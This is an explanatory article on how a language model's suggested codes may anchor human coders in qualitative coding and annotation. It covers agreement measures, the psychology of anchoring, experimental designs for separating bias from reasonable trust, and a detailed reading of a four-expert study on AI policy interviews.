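# Anchoring on a language model's labels in human annotation and qualitative coding

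## How could a model's first label influence the person who codes the text?

In qualitative coding, a researcher reads interviews, survey answers or social-media posts and gives each passage a code, which is a short label for what the passage is about. The researcher can then count how often a subject comes up or collect everything people said about it. Computer scientists do much the same work, mostly to produce examples for training or testing software, but they call it annotation and tend to call the codes labels.

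Because coding is slow, many researchers in the past few years have used a large language model for the first pass. This is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can answer questions about a passage. The model proposes a code and a person checks it, which works only if the person notices when a code is wrong. But the person reads each passage with an answer already beside it, and psychologists have known for fifty years that a first answer can pull later judgements toward itself even when it is uninformative. They call this anchoring. Strictly, the term covers only the part of the pull that isn't justified by the first answer's value as evidence.

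### A passage, a codebook and a suggestion

Take an invented study of why patients stop going to a clinic. One man tells the interviewer:

"The bus comes twice a day, so one appointment eats the whole morning. My boss doesn't pay me for mornings I'm not there. After a while I just stopped going."

The researchers have a codebook that defines the three permitted codes: *distance* (trouble getting to the clinic), *cost* (money spent or wages lost) and *distrust* (doubts about the staff or the treatment). Each passage gets one code, for the main obstacle. The model suggests *distance*. The coder, Ana, reads the passage, notices the mention of a bus, agrees, and records *distance*.

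That code is defensible. A coder who never saw the suggestion might also have recorded *cost*, since the lost wages are what make the lost morning matter. The finished data cannot show whether Ana would have chosen it on her own, because her final code looks the same whether she weighed both readings or stopped at the mention of the bus.

Ana was doing deductive coding, in which the codes exist before the reading starts. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues, 2025) explains that in inductive coding the researcher creates the codes while reading, and that many projects mix the two. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied both. Four policy experts read interviews about AI policy in India and drew up a list of topics (inductive), then assigned topics from the agreed list of 20 to paragraphs of other interviews (deductive). A model's suggestion can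 pull a passage toward the wrong code in deductive coding, while in inductive coding it can determine which codes exist at all. Even a careful reader can't later assign a passage to a topic that was left off the list.

Researchers divide the work between people and models in roughly three ways. In the oldest, people do all the coding. Pew Research Center (2020) tested a coding scheme this way on 57,599 open-ended survey answers from 9,940 respondents, and had every answer independently coded three times. Codings are independent when coders record their codes before discussing the items with each other. A scheme is reliable when different people following the same instructions tend to reach the same code.

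In the second workflow, which annotation researchers call pre-annotation, the model labels the text first and a person reviews the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on a deliberately ambiguous task with crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. In the third workflow, people code first and see the model's labels afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, used this order to keep the first human judgements independent. Projects can also fall between these workflows. Kirsten and colleagues describe a range from minimal to high AI involvement, including arrangements in which the AI drafts parts of the codebook and a researcher approves them. They also repeat a concern from earlier research that people will accept plausible suggestions without questioning them.

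### How to count agreement

Suppose Ana codes 100 passages without seeing any suggestions, and the model separately codes the same 100.

| Ana's code | Model: distance | Model: cost | Model: distrust | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| cost | 12 | 16 | 2 | 30 |
| distrust | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Model's total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Ana and the model chose the same code for 45 + 16 + 16 = 77 passages, so they agree 77% of the time.

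Some of those matches would turn up even if both had coded with their eyes shut. A teaching page, Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, gives the extreme case: two coders who put every item under the same heading agree 100% of the time, and they would do so without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

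Expected agreement comes from the totals. Ana uses *distance* for 50% of passages and the model uses it for 60%, so by chance they would both pick it for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of them. The same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for *cost* and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for *distrust*. The sum is 0.40. Observed agreement is 0.77, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and negative values mean less.

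Kappa treats both coders alike, whereas precision and recall take one set of codes as the reference and grade the other against it. The model used the code *cost* 20 times and Ana agreed on 16, so with her codes as the reference, the model's precision for *cost* is 16/20 = 0.80. Ana used the code 30 times and the model applied it to 16 of those passages, so its recall is 16/30 = 0.53. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.64 here, and it drops sharply if either one is low.

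When this model labels a passage *cost*, its label usually matches Ana's, but it misses nearly half of the *cost* passages and labels 12 of the 14 it misses *distance*. A reviewer would therefore see the same mistake repeatedly. Survey statisticians distinguish this kind of correlated error, in which particular coders systematically tend toward the wrong code, from uncorrelated error, which is random (Patrick Sturgis, conference abstract, American National Election Studies website). Random errors partly cancel in a large dataset, but correlated errors accumulate. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier annotation research which found that the errors left after pre-annotation follow a pattern more often than the errors people make alone.

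Two further measures apply only when someone reviews suggestions. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer leaves in place, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions the reviewer changes. If we treat Ana's codes as correct, the model is wrong on 23 passages and right on 77. If a second coder, Ben, reviews the suggestions and leaves 12 of the 23 wrong ones in place, his undercorrection rate is 12/23, or 52%. If he also changes 7 of the 77 right ones, his overcorrection rate is 7/77, or 9%.

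Calculating either rate requires a known right answer. Beck and colleagues had one because their task was to read emissions figures from company tables that experts had already checked. A label for the text about the man and his bus can only be compared with another reader's opinion. Agreement between reviewers can't replace a right answer. If Ben and a colleague review the same suggestions and both rely on them, their kappa goes up, and Beck and colleagues warn that agreement measured this way may overstate the quality of the codes.

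### The wheel of fortune

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for the participants' own estimate. People who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave a median of 45%. Payments for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

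People can also anchor on their own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median guess was 2,250 in the group that saw the numbers in descending order and 512 in the group that saw them in ascending order, presumably because students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. This kind of anchoring matters for any workflow that relies on a coder's first impression being unbiased.

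Psychologists have since found anchoring in price estimates, negotiations and court sentences, and its effect on numerical judgments is among the more robust findings in the field. But it did not appear in a few experiments on what people would pay for goods, in which participants could plainly see that a die or a random-number generator had produced the anchor. Perhaps some participants in the wheel experiment suspected that the number meant something.

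Why anchoring happens is much less settled. Tversky and Kahneman explained it as insufficient adjustment, in which a person starts at the anchor and moves away from it step by step, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose someone finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible for African countries' share of UN membership. They would stop at 45% if they started from 65%, and at 25% if they started from 10%.

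Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this into a testable formal model. In the model, a person moves by a fixed step after each pause, so someone who shifts 5 points a second gets from 65 to 55 in two seconds and to 45 in four. With less time, the estimate should be nearer the anchor. They tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with a total of 898 people. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints set at about half or twice the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones, for rivers that were equally long on average, so the anchoring effect was large. But people with a two-minute limit were not significantly more anchored than people with no limit. This is a weak test on its own, since the group with the limit did not report feeling more hurried.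 However, time also made no difference in the other three studies, which used different tasks and limits.

The main rival explanation is the selective accessibility model, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler put forward in the 1990s. According to this model, people treat the anchor as a hypothesis and look for reasons why it could be right. Those reasons then come to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias* (Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger, 2000) describes the same process. An experiment in Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* found that the strength of the anchor depended on whether the information it had brought to mind applied to the later question.

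This account is also disputed. Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified by experiments that other researchers published in 2019 and 2021. They still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising option for future work, though not the one they tested. Anyone who uses anchoring research to explain how coders respond to a model's suggestions is therefore relying on a well-established effect with no agreed mechanism.

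### From numbers to categories

Taken literally, adjustment applies to coding only where the codes form a scale, such as a rating of how hostile a post is from 1 to 5. Tversky and Kahneman tied adjustment to numerical prediction, and most codes are names without an order. A coder can't stop too early on the way from *distance* to *distrust*, because there are no points between them.

A looser version of adjustment might apply to labels. Many projects allow several codes per passage. In the study of Indian AI policy, the experts usually gave each paragraph between one and three topics. A reviewer who receives a set of topics from the model edits it by removing one, adding another and checking whether the result looks acceptable. If the reviewer stops at the first acceptable set, it will stay close to the model's, much as the estimates stayed close to the number on the wheel. So far this is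 only an analogy, and adjustment has trouble explaining even the numerical estimates it was meant to explain.

Selective retrieval doesn't require a scale. If Ana is given the label *distance*, she asks whether the passage is about distance and sees at once that the bus fits. She is still thinking about the bus when she reads the sentence about wages, so it looks like a detail of the bus problem. This mechanism may even work more easily in coding than in trivia questions. Someone who estimates what share of UN members are African has to search memory, and much of the dispute over selective accessibility concerns how an anchor affects memory. Ana has the whole text on her screen, so the label only has to affect which sentence she treats as most important.

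Röseler and colleagues give some grounds for caution about assuming that a label can anchor a coder's judgement. Two of their four studies replaced open numerical estimates with other tasks. In one, people answered on a visual scale, and the anchoring effect was inconsistent. In the other, people judged whether a grid held more b's or more d's, and the effect disappeared. Choosing between two letters is closer to picking a code than estimating a distance in kilometres is, but it is still very different from interpreting an interview, because anyone with enough time can count the letters.

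The same researchers describe an experiment by Yik and colleagues (2019) that is closer to coding. Participants read stories and inferred what the characters felt, with words instead of numbers as anchors. The anchors had a stronger effect on people who were short of time. This is a single study, and it was not preregistered.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three classes: compliant, drifting and prohibited. Its accuracy was 76% without an earlier label and 68% when a wrong label was attached. The share of its answers that matched that wrong label rose from 11% to 19%. The model sometimes chose the same wrong class without seeing a label, so a raw count of matches would have overstated the label's effect. The result shows that a label can shift a classification even without a number,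 although the three classes run from harmless to forbidden and so still involve a scale to some extent. It is not evidence about how people read.

### Other reasons to keep a suggestion

If an experiment finds that people agree with the model more often after seeing its codes, anchoring could be the cause, but so could at least three other things.

One possible influence is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking because a machine produced it. Automation bias depends on what the person believes about the source, while anchoring occurred even when the number came from a wheel of fortune, which had no authority. Beck and colleagues review studies of the opposite reaction, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust automated decisions and grow more distrustful after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall. Reactions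 to the source can therefore move people toward a suggestion or away from it, whereas anchoring alone should only move them toward it.

A coder may also keep the model's label to save effort. In a typical review screen the suggested code is already filled in, so keeping it takes one click, while replacing it takes a decision, a look at the codebook and a few more clicks. A similar problem arises in panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly. Some of these surveys remind respondents of their previous answer before asking about the present, to help memory and avoid spurious changes. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, examined the risk that respondents falsely accept the old answer as still true. A respondent who says "yes, same as last year" to get through the interview may not have been anchored at all. Similarly, a coder at passage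 80 of 100 on a Friday afternoon may accept the model's label just to finish, without having been anchored by it.

Finally, people might follow the model because they should. Suppose the model picks the right code 80% of the time and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two codes. Ana has read the passage and finds *distance* and *cost* equally likely. If *distance* is right, the model picks it with probability 0.8. If *cost* is right, the model still picks *distance* with probability 0.1. After seeing the model suggest *distance*, Ana should consider it 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, likely, so accepting the suggestion is good judgement. If she had started out 90% sure of *cost*, the same suggestion would raise *distance* only to 47%. *Cost* would still be slightly more likely, so she should keep her own code.

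This sum makes the generous assumption that the model's mistakes are unrelated to Ana's. A passage that opens with a bus timetable may mislead both of them in the same direction, and then the model's agreement with her first impression is weaker evidence than it seems. People can also sincerely overestimate the model's accuracy. Even so, some of the movement toward a suggestion will usually be justified, and that part shouldn't count as anchoring.

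### What survey statisticians already knew

Survey offices have long had people check each other's codes, and researchers documented the weakness of these checks well before language models. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) distinguish dependent verification, in which the checker looks for errors in the first result, from independent verification, in which the checker redoes the work without seeing that result. In their experiments with dependent verification, checkers of coded answers missed at least half of the errors. Field workers who checked lists of housing units, which surveys use to draw samples, added only 81% of the missing units.

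Model-first coding with human review is dependent verification with a new kind of first coder. Those survey checkers can't have missed errors because they trusted AI, so at least some of the problem lies in the checking itself. But the figures don't isolate anchoring, because some errors are hard to spot under any procedure. Lyberg and colleagues say that mistakes also occur in independent verification, which costs more and is more complex to run.

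To explain why checkers miss so much, Lyberg and colleagues drew four principles from social psychology. Beck and colleagues restated them for people who review AI suggestions and worked out what each would lead one to expect:

1. People try to keep mental effort low, so they may accept a suggestion without evaluating it properly. If correcting takes extra work, such as typing in the right value, they should correct less.
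2. People decide by rules of thumb instead of assessing each case. One such rule is to trust first impressions, so the quality of the first few suggestions should affect how many errors people let through later, and how many good suggestions they change.
3. Liking, familiarity and perceived competence can override reasoning. People's attitudes to AI and automation should therefore affect their accuracy and how often they correct.
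4. People expect a system to follow some logic instead of behaving randomly. They assume that a suggestion has a reason behind it, and leave it alone even when it is wrong.

Beck and colleagues tested the first three explanations in an experiment with 2,784 participants. They drew no hypothesis from the fourth because they could not observe what people assumed about the system, and undercorrection alone would not show that this assumption was the cause. The fourth explanation still seems to suit language models well. If a model codes lost wages as *distance* twelve times, rather than making twelve unrelated errors, it looks as if it is applying a rule, and a reviewer may wonder whether she has missed something in the codebook's definition of *distance*.

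The principles overlap with the explanations above. The first is economy of effort, and the third takes in a good part of automation bias. None of them is anchoring in the strict sense, although a checker who leans on a rule of thumb may well be anchored too. The explanations do part ways over when the pull should grow and when it should go away:

| Explanation | The pull should grow when | The pull should go away when |
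|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | people have little time, and the codes form a scale or an editable set | each passage takes one code from an unordered list |
| Selective retrieval | the passage contains something that fits the suggested code | nothing in the passage fits it |
| Automation bias | people believe that a capable machine produced the code | people believe that the same code did not come from a machine |
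| Saving effort | changing a code takes more work than keeping it | keeping and changing take equal work |
| Reasonable trust | the model has a good record and the person is unsure | people know that the suggestion is random |

Few real coders will fit only one row of the table. Ana may accept *distance* partly because the model did well on the last twenty passages, which is sensible. For the same reason, she may save effort by reading this passage less closely, and she may read it with the bus in mind. Each of these increases her agreement with the model. To find out how much of the increase is anchoring, an experimenter has to show people some suggestions that do not deserve their trust and compare their labels with those of similar people who see no suggestion.

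## How can anchoring be told apart from taking good advice?

People who label thousands of short texts miss some labels that apply. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators marked what each of more than 10,000 texts revealed about its speaker. The labels they applied were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But recall was often around 0.5, so for many labels they missed about half of the texts that should have had them. For example, they didn't apply *vegetarian* to the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" (this doesn't look vegetarian), which the model labelled correctly.

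These figures probably understate how well people annotate, because they come from a subset that concentrates on disagreements between people and the model, and the expert who produced the reference labels was also analysing the model's errors. Still, an annotator who had seen the model's label for that sentence would probably have fixed the slip, which would have both increased her agreement with the model and improved the data.

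Following a wrong suggestion isn't necessarily a bias. Collins (2025) argues this in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, discussing an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which online workers predicted, with advice from an AI, whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples consistent with that figure. In the test, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which left it 58% accurate, and treated acceptance of the reversed predictions as a sign of anchoring. Collins objects that the workers had good reason to trust the AI. In a second experiment, workers with AI advice did worse than unaided workers where the AI was wrong, but better where it was right.

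So an experiment has to show both that labels moved toward the model's and whether they got worse. Before anyone calls the movement a bias, the experiment also has to show whether the coder had reason to expect worse labels.

### Withholding the suggestions from some coders

The most direct way to test whether suggestions change labels is to randomly assign who sees them. If the groups are large enough, they should differ in little else, so a difference in their labels is the effect of the suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used separate groups in this way, with five people labelling every quote in each condition. It also varied the wording on the screen, showing one group "Suggested tags" and another "Suggested tags from AI". This helps separate automation bias from anchoring, although a crowd worker may well guess where unattributed tags come from.

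Studies with experts rarely have enough people for separate groups, so the same experts often work under every condition. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) did this with analysts who assigned topics to school improvement plans. They rotated the plans so that no condition got only the easy ones. But all the analysts worked first without suggestions, then with them, and finally with suggestions plus a warning about anchoring, so practice and fatigue could explain part of any difference between conditions.

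A third option is to compare people with themselves. The coder records a code, sees the suggestion and then decides whether to change her mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual measure:

switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the system / decisions with initial disagreement

If Ana disagrees with the model on 20 passages and changes her code to the model's on 5 of them, her switch fraction is 0.25. For answers on a continuous scale, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a similar measure called weight of advice. Someone who answers 40, is advised 60, and changes their answer to 50 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5.

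This design shows when an individual coder changes her mind, which a comparison of groups cannot show. But it differs from model-first coding because Ana has already read the passage and chosen a code before she sees the suggestion. If seeing *distance* first would affect which sentences she notices while reading, the switch fraction won't measure that effect.

### Planting wrong suggestions

An experimenter can test whether suggestions make labels worse by planting wrong ones in a task with known right answers. Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions in their emissions experiment by hand and presented them as the work of an AI. They scored people on seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one. The scores included undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, and overcorrection, the share of right suggestions that they changed.

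Researchers who study AI advice more generally tend to call these mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure them, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A person therefore has to keep both rates low, since anyone can get an overcorrection rate of zero by accepting everything or an undercorrection rate of zero by rejecting everything.

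Suppose Ben and Chloe review the same ten suggestions, of which six are right and four are wrong. Whenever Ben changes a wrong suggestion, he replaces it with the right code.

| | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Right suggestions changed | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Undercorrection | 50% | 100% |
| Overcorrection | 0% | 33% |
| Final codes that match the model | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
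| Final codes that are right | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Ben and Chloe both agree with the model eight times out of ten, but Ben's number of correct codes has risen from six to eight, while Chloe's has fallen to four.

A high undercorrection rate doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the errors. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules. The suggestion may have stopped them from thinking about the rules, or they may not have understood the rules and would have made the same mistakes on a blank form. The suggestion for one difficult table was right, but only 21% of people judged it correctly. Anchoring can't explain that failure, because it would have pulled them toward the right answer.

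An unassisted group would help here, but Beck and colleagues say they were unable to include one. Suppose coders who see no suggestions give the model's wrong code on one of the four passages where the model is wrong, and Ben, who sees the suggestions, gives it on two. Only the difference, one passage in four, needs to be explained by the suggestions.

That comparison still doesn't show whether Ben's trust was reasonable. An experimenter could tell people the suggestions' true error rate. In a stricter version, close to the wheel of fortune experiment, the experimenter would tell them that a computer had drawn the suggestions at random. If the suggestions still influenced people's labels, that influence could not be a response to good advice. This design would be less realistic, because nobody sets up a real coding project with random suggestions, and people might dismiss them far more readily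 than a model's.

### Different suggestions and blind judges

Planted errors require an answer key, which interview coding seldom has. Researchers can instead give different coders different suggestions for the same passage. Half of them could see *distance* beside the passage about the bus, and the other half *cost*. If 70% of the first group then record *distance*, against 40% of the second, the suggestions can't have moved both groups toward the right code, because the codebook allows only one main obstacle. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used this design with the output of two parsers (programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence), and found that the reviewed labels were closer to the output of whichever parser the reviewer had seen.

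The design shows that suggestions determine some of the final labels, but not which labels are worse. It also cannot detect mistakes that both sources make, because those affect all annotators in the same way. Berzak and colleagues could look for such mistakes because they also had people label the same sentences from scratch.

Blind judging assesses the quality of labels by having someone who took no part in the coding pick the better of two labels for a passage, without knowing where either came from. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare people with language models. Three trained coders and five models independently applied a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Overlap between two coders was the number of codes they shared on a message divided by the number that either of them used. It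 averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which would usually be taken to mean that the models coded badly.

An education researcher then judged 855 pairs of code sets blind. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, and the researcher had a preference, it was for the person's codes 51.5% of the time. The split was nearly even, but the researcher was evidently not choosing at random, since codes from Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model against human coders, won only 37% of their decided comparisons with people's codes.

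The judge sometimes rejected what people agreed on. On a code for English language arts skills, the human coders' overlap with each other was 0.48, close to their average. In disputed cases, the judge endorsed this code 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% when a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared too narrow a reading. The coders may have come to share it during their three rounds of calibration together. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the coders, and one judge's decisions are weak evidence that a shared reading is wrong.

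Nobody in that study saw a suggestion before coding, so the study is not evidence of anchoring. To study anchoring, the same method would compare the labels of assisted coders with those of unassisted coders. If the assisted labels came out better, the suggestions would have been useful, but the coders might still have been anchored, because someone who copies an excellent model's labels without reading the passages will also produce excellent labels.

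### How many suggestions do people adopt?

When a study reports only how often annotators agreed with the language model, simple algebra gives a rough idea of how strongly its labels influenced them. The algebraic model below is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these experiments.

Suppose unassisted coders match the language model on a share *p* of passages. Assisted coders adopt the suggestion outright on a share *a* and code the rest as if they had never seen it. They match the model on every passage where they adopt its suggestion, and on a share *p* of the others. Their total agreement with the model, *q*, is therefore

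q = a + (1 − a)p

which rearranges to

a = (q − p) / (1 − p)

In the experiment with school improvement plans, agreement with the model rose from 54.6% without suggestions to 73.4% with them. That gives *a* = (0.734 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546), or about 0.41, as if the analysts had adopted 41 of every 100 suggestions without further thought. They would have chosen the model's label anyway for more than half of those 41, so only about 19 labels in 100 changed. The formula is the group version of the switch fraction and gives the share of expected disagreements that the suggestions turned into agreements.

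The 41% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every passage is alike. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this kind of assumption with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers, who all applied the codebooks of 14 political science papers. Models and people disagreed mostly on texts that also divided people. For example, unassisted coders might match the model on 90% of passages in an easy half and only 19% in a hard half, which still averages about 54.6%. If coders adopt suggestions only on the hard half, they need to adopt just 23 of every 100 suggestions overall to reach 73.4%. The same number of labels change as before, but the estimate of blind adoption is nearly halved.

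The formula also assumes that coders never reject a label because the language model suggested it. If a few do so out of distrust, the true adoption share is higher than the formula gives. In addition, *a* combines bias with persuasion. A coder who rereads the passage, is convinced by the language model's argument for *distance* and changes her mind raises *a* as much as one who accepts the label without thinking.

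### When two coders see the same suggestions

Shared suggestions can make two coders agree more often, and the same illustration shows by how much. Let *r* be the rate at which they agree when neither sees a suggestion, and suppose that each decides independently which suggestions to adopt.

| Who adopts the suggestion | Share of passages | How often the two codes match |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders | a² | always |
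| One coder | 2a(1 − a) | p |
| Neither coder | (1 − a)² | r |

If only one coder adopts the suggestion, the two codes match when the other coder would have chosen the model's code anyway, which happens at rate *p*. Multiplying across and adding up gives

agreement between coders = a² + 2a(1 − a)p + (1 − a)²r

If *p* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.60, and both coders adopt 40% of the suggestions, their agreement rate rises from 0.60 to 0.16 + 0.264 + 0.216 = 0.64. If they adopt 70%, it rises to about 0.78. Yet neither coder has read the passages more carefully, and there is no more independent evidence. At 70% adoption, both coders copy the model's code on 49% of the passages.

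The increase is larger if the coders tend to adopt suggestions on the same passages, which seems likely when some passages are harder than others. If they adopt 40% each and the passages coincide completely, agreement reaches 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.76 instead of 0.64. A little adoption can also lower agreement. If the coders adopt 10% each independently, it falls slightly, to 0.595, because one coder often copies the model on a passage where the two would otherwise have agreed on something else. Berzak and colleagues warn of this spurious disagreement as well as spurious agreement.

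In a 1993 report on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English, annotators agreed on 92.8% of word-class labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Copying need not explain the whole gain. Berzak and colleagues had two people label sentences from scratch and two others each review one person's labels, so the reviewers did not share a starting point. Agreement on word classes still rose from 94.8% to 95.7% because the reviewers corrected slips.

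Cohen's kappa doesn't solve the problem, because it corrects for chance matches but not for matches that two coders took from the same source. Among the analysts of school improvement plans, average kappa was 0.57 without suggestions and 0.71 with them. A reader who saw only the second figure might think the team was better trained. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* argues that researchers can treat such a rise as a good sign only if they are confident that the model's suggestions are more correct than people's own judgements. Agreement between coders who saw the suggestions can't establish this.

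## Do experts code differently after seeing the model's labels?

Two experiments compared what experts recorded with and without a language model's suggestions. In both, the experts' labels moved toward the model's. Experts who started from a model's list of topics also ended with a much shorter list than those who started without one. But both experiments are small, and one result in the second seems to contradict the rest.

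### Making the list of topics

Choi and colleagues used eight interviews of about an hour each, in which a policy researcher asked prominent people from government, business and civil society about AI policy in India. All four experts had a background in policy studies, and one specialised in Indian policy. The model was a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The experts saw its topics as labels on highlighted text, in the same program they used for their own coding, and never typed questions to it.

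The experts' first task was inductive. They worked in two pairs, and each pair covered the same four interviews, two per person. One pair worked unassisted, while the other also received a list of 22 topics the model had found in these interviews, along with transcripts in which the model had marked where each topic came up. Each expert wrote a list of topics alone and then agreed on a joint list with their partner.

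The unassisted pair ended up with 27 topics and the assisted pair with 12. The assisted experts mostly merged or deleted the model's topics and seldom proposed new ones. The model's list also did not cover at all five subjects that the unassisted pair considered important, including policing and surveillance. Most of the five came up rarely, but civil society advocacy covered 16.4% of the material when the experts coded these interviews.

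About half of the gap between 27 and 12 topics arose when the partners combined their lists, so the suggestions may not explain all of it. The unassisted experts had found 14 and 21 topics on their own, with 8 in common, and they kept them all, which gives 14 + 21 − 8 = 27. The assisted experts had found 14 and 12, with 6 in common, so keeping everything would have given them 14 + 12 − 6 = 20, but they cut the list to 12. The model's suggestions may still have led to that cut, because its topics were broad and overlapped. Its list included both "Cybersecurity and Data Protection" and "Data Governance and Privacy", for example, and anyone tidying it would want to merge a few entries. Alternatively, these two experts may just have liked short lists, and with only one pair in each condition, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

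The unassisted pair also had some exposure to the model. Before the work began, the researchers showed all four experts two example topics with definitions, and both appear word for word on the model's list. This probably made the two pairs' lists more alike. But the unassisted experts also knew that their colleagues were getting suggestions, which may have spurred them to find more topics.

### Assigning topics to paragraphs

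For the second task, the experts agreed on a list of 20 topics and assigned them to the paragraphs of the four remaining interviews, which averaged 44 paragraphs each. Each expert coded one interview unassisted and another with the model's topics already marked. They had to check the model's topics and correct them where necessary.

Average agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them (Choi and colleagues write these as 43.9% and 71.5%). The averages conceal large differences between the four people:

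| Expert | Kappa with the model, unassisted | Kappa with the model, assisted | Words per minute, unassisted | Words per minute, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

The model's precision was 44% when measured against the unassisted experts' codes, meaning that those experts had chosen 44 of every 100 topics the model assigned. Assisted experts kept 71 of every 100. If the two groups of codings are otherwise comparable, experts working alone would have left out 56 of every 100, and the suggestions led them to keep 27 of those 56, or about half.

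The assisted experts deleted 29 of every 100 topics the model suggested and added others of their own. The model's recall against their final codes was 79.5%, so it had not suggested about a fifth of the topics they recorded. Its recall against the unassisted codes was 57.7%.

The shift also varied between interviews. In one, the model's precision rose from 31% when measured against the unassisted expert to 85% when measured against the assisted one. In another, it rose only from 68% to 71%.

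The experts' average reading speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, an increase of 133%. These figures exclude Expert 4, whose work was interrupted throughout the second task. With Expert 4 included, the average rose from 135 to 221, an increase of 64%.

Choi and colleagues remark that speed tended to rise along with agreement, but the four experts' results don't clearly show this. Expert 3 became almost four times as fast while agreement hardly changed, and Expert 4, who moved furthest toward the model's labels, slowed down. Four people coding different interviews are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, but their results are a reason not to treat fast work as a sign of copying.

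### How much can four experts show?

Choi and colleagues argue that the suggestions must have caused the closer agreement, because nothing else differed between the conditions, and that the experts had therefore become anchored to the model. The study's design gives good support for the claim that the suggestions changed the labels. Each expert and each interview appears once in each condition, so neither a generous expert nor an easy interview could alone produce the average difference. Two experts began with the assisted interview and two with the unassisted one, which also balances the effects of practice and fatigue.

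The design can't balance out a bad match between one person and one text. Expert 4's unassisted kappa of 0.29 is the lowest in the table, and it comes from an interview the expert coded very quickly between interruptions. The researchers dropped Expert 4's times but kept the labels. Without those labels, the average kappas would be 0.49 and 0.67, and the gap would shrink from 0.28 to 0.18. The effect would still be sizeable and go the same way for everyone.

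The statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is. It gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the suggestions had no effect. But the researchers treated the 176 paragraphs in each condition as separate observations, and paragraphs that one person codes in one interview aren't independent. Someone who interprets a topic broadly will apply it to many of them. A paired t-test that counts each expert as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.09, because the four gains range from 0.03 to 0.55. That is weak evidence on its own. The case for an effect depends more on all four experts having moved in the same direction, and on whether other experiments find the same.

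None of the unassisted coding was entirely free of the model's influence. Experts 1 and 2 had worked from its topics in the first task, and Experts 3 and 4 had just reviewed its labels on another interview. The shared codebook also contained some of the model's wording. Its definitions of "Digital Governance" and "Marginalized Populations" are identical to the model's, and its definition of "Gender Issues" is the last part of the model's longer definition of "Gender Studies". This probably pushed the unassisted codes closer to the model's, in which case the experiment understates the effect of seeing suggestions.

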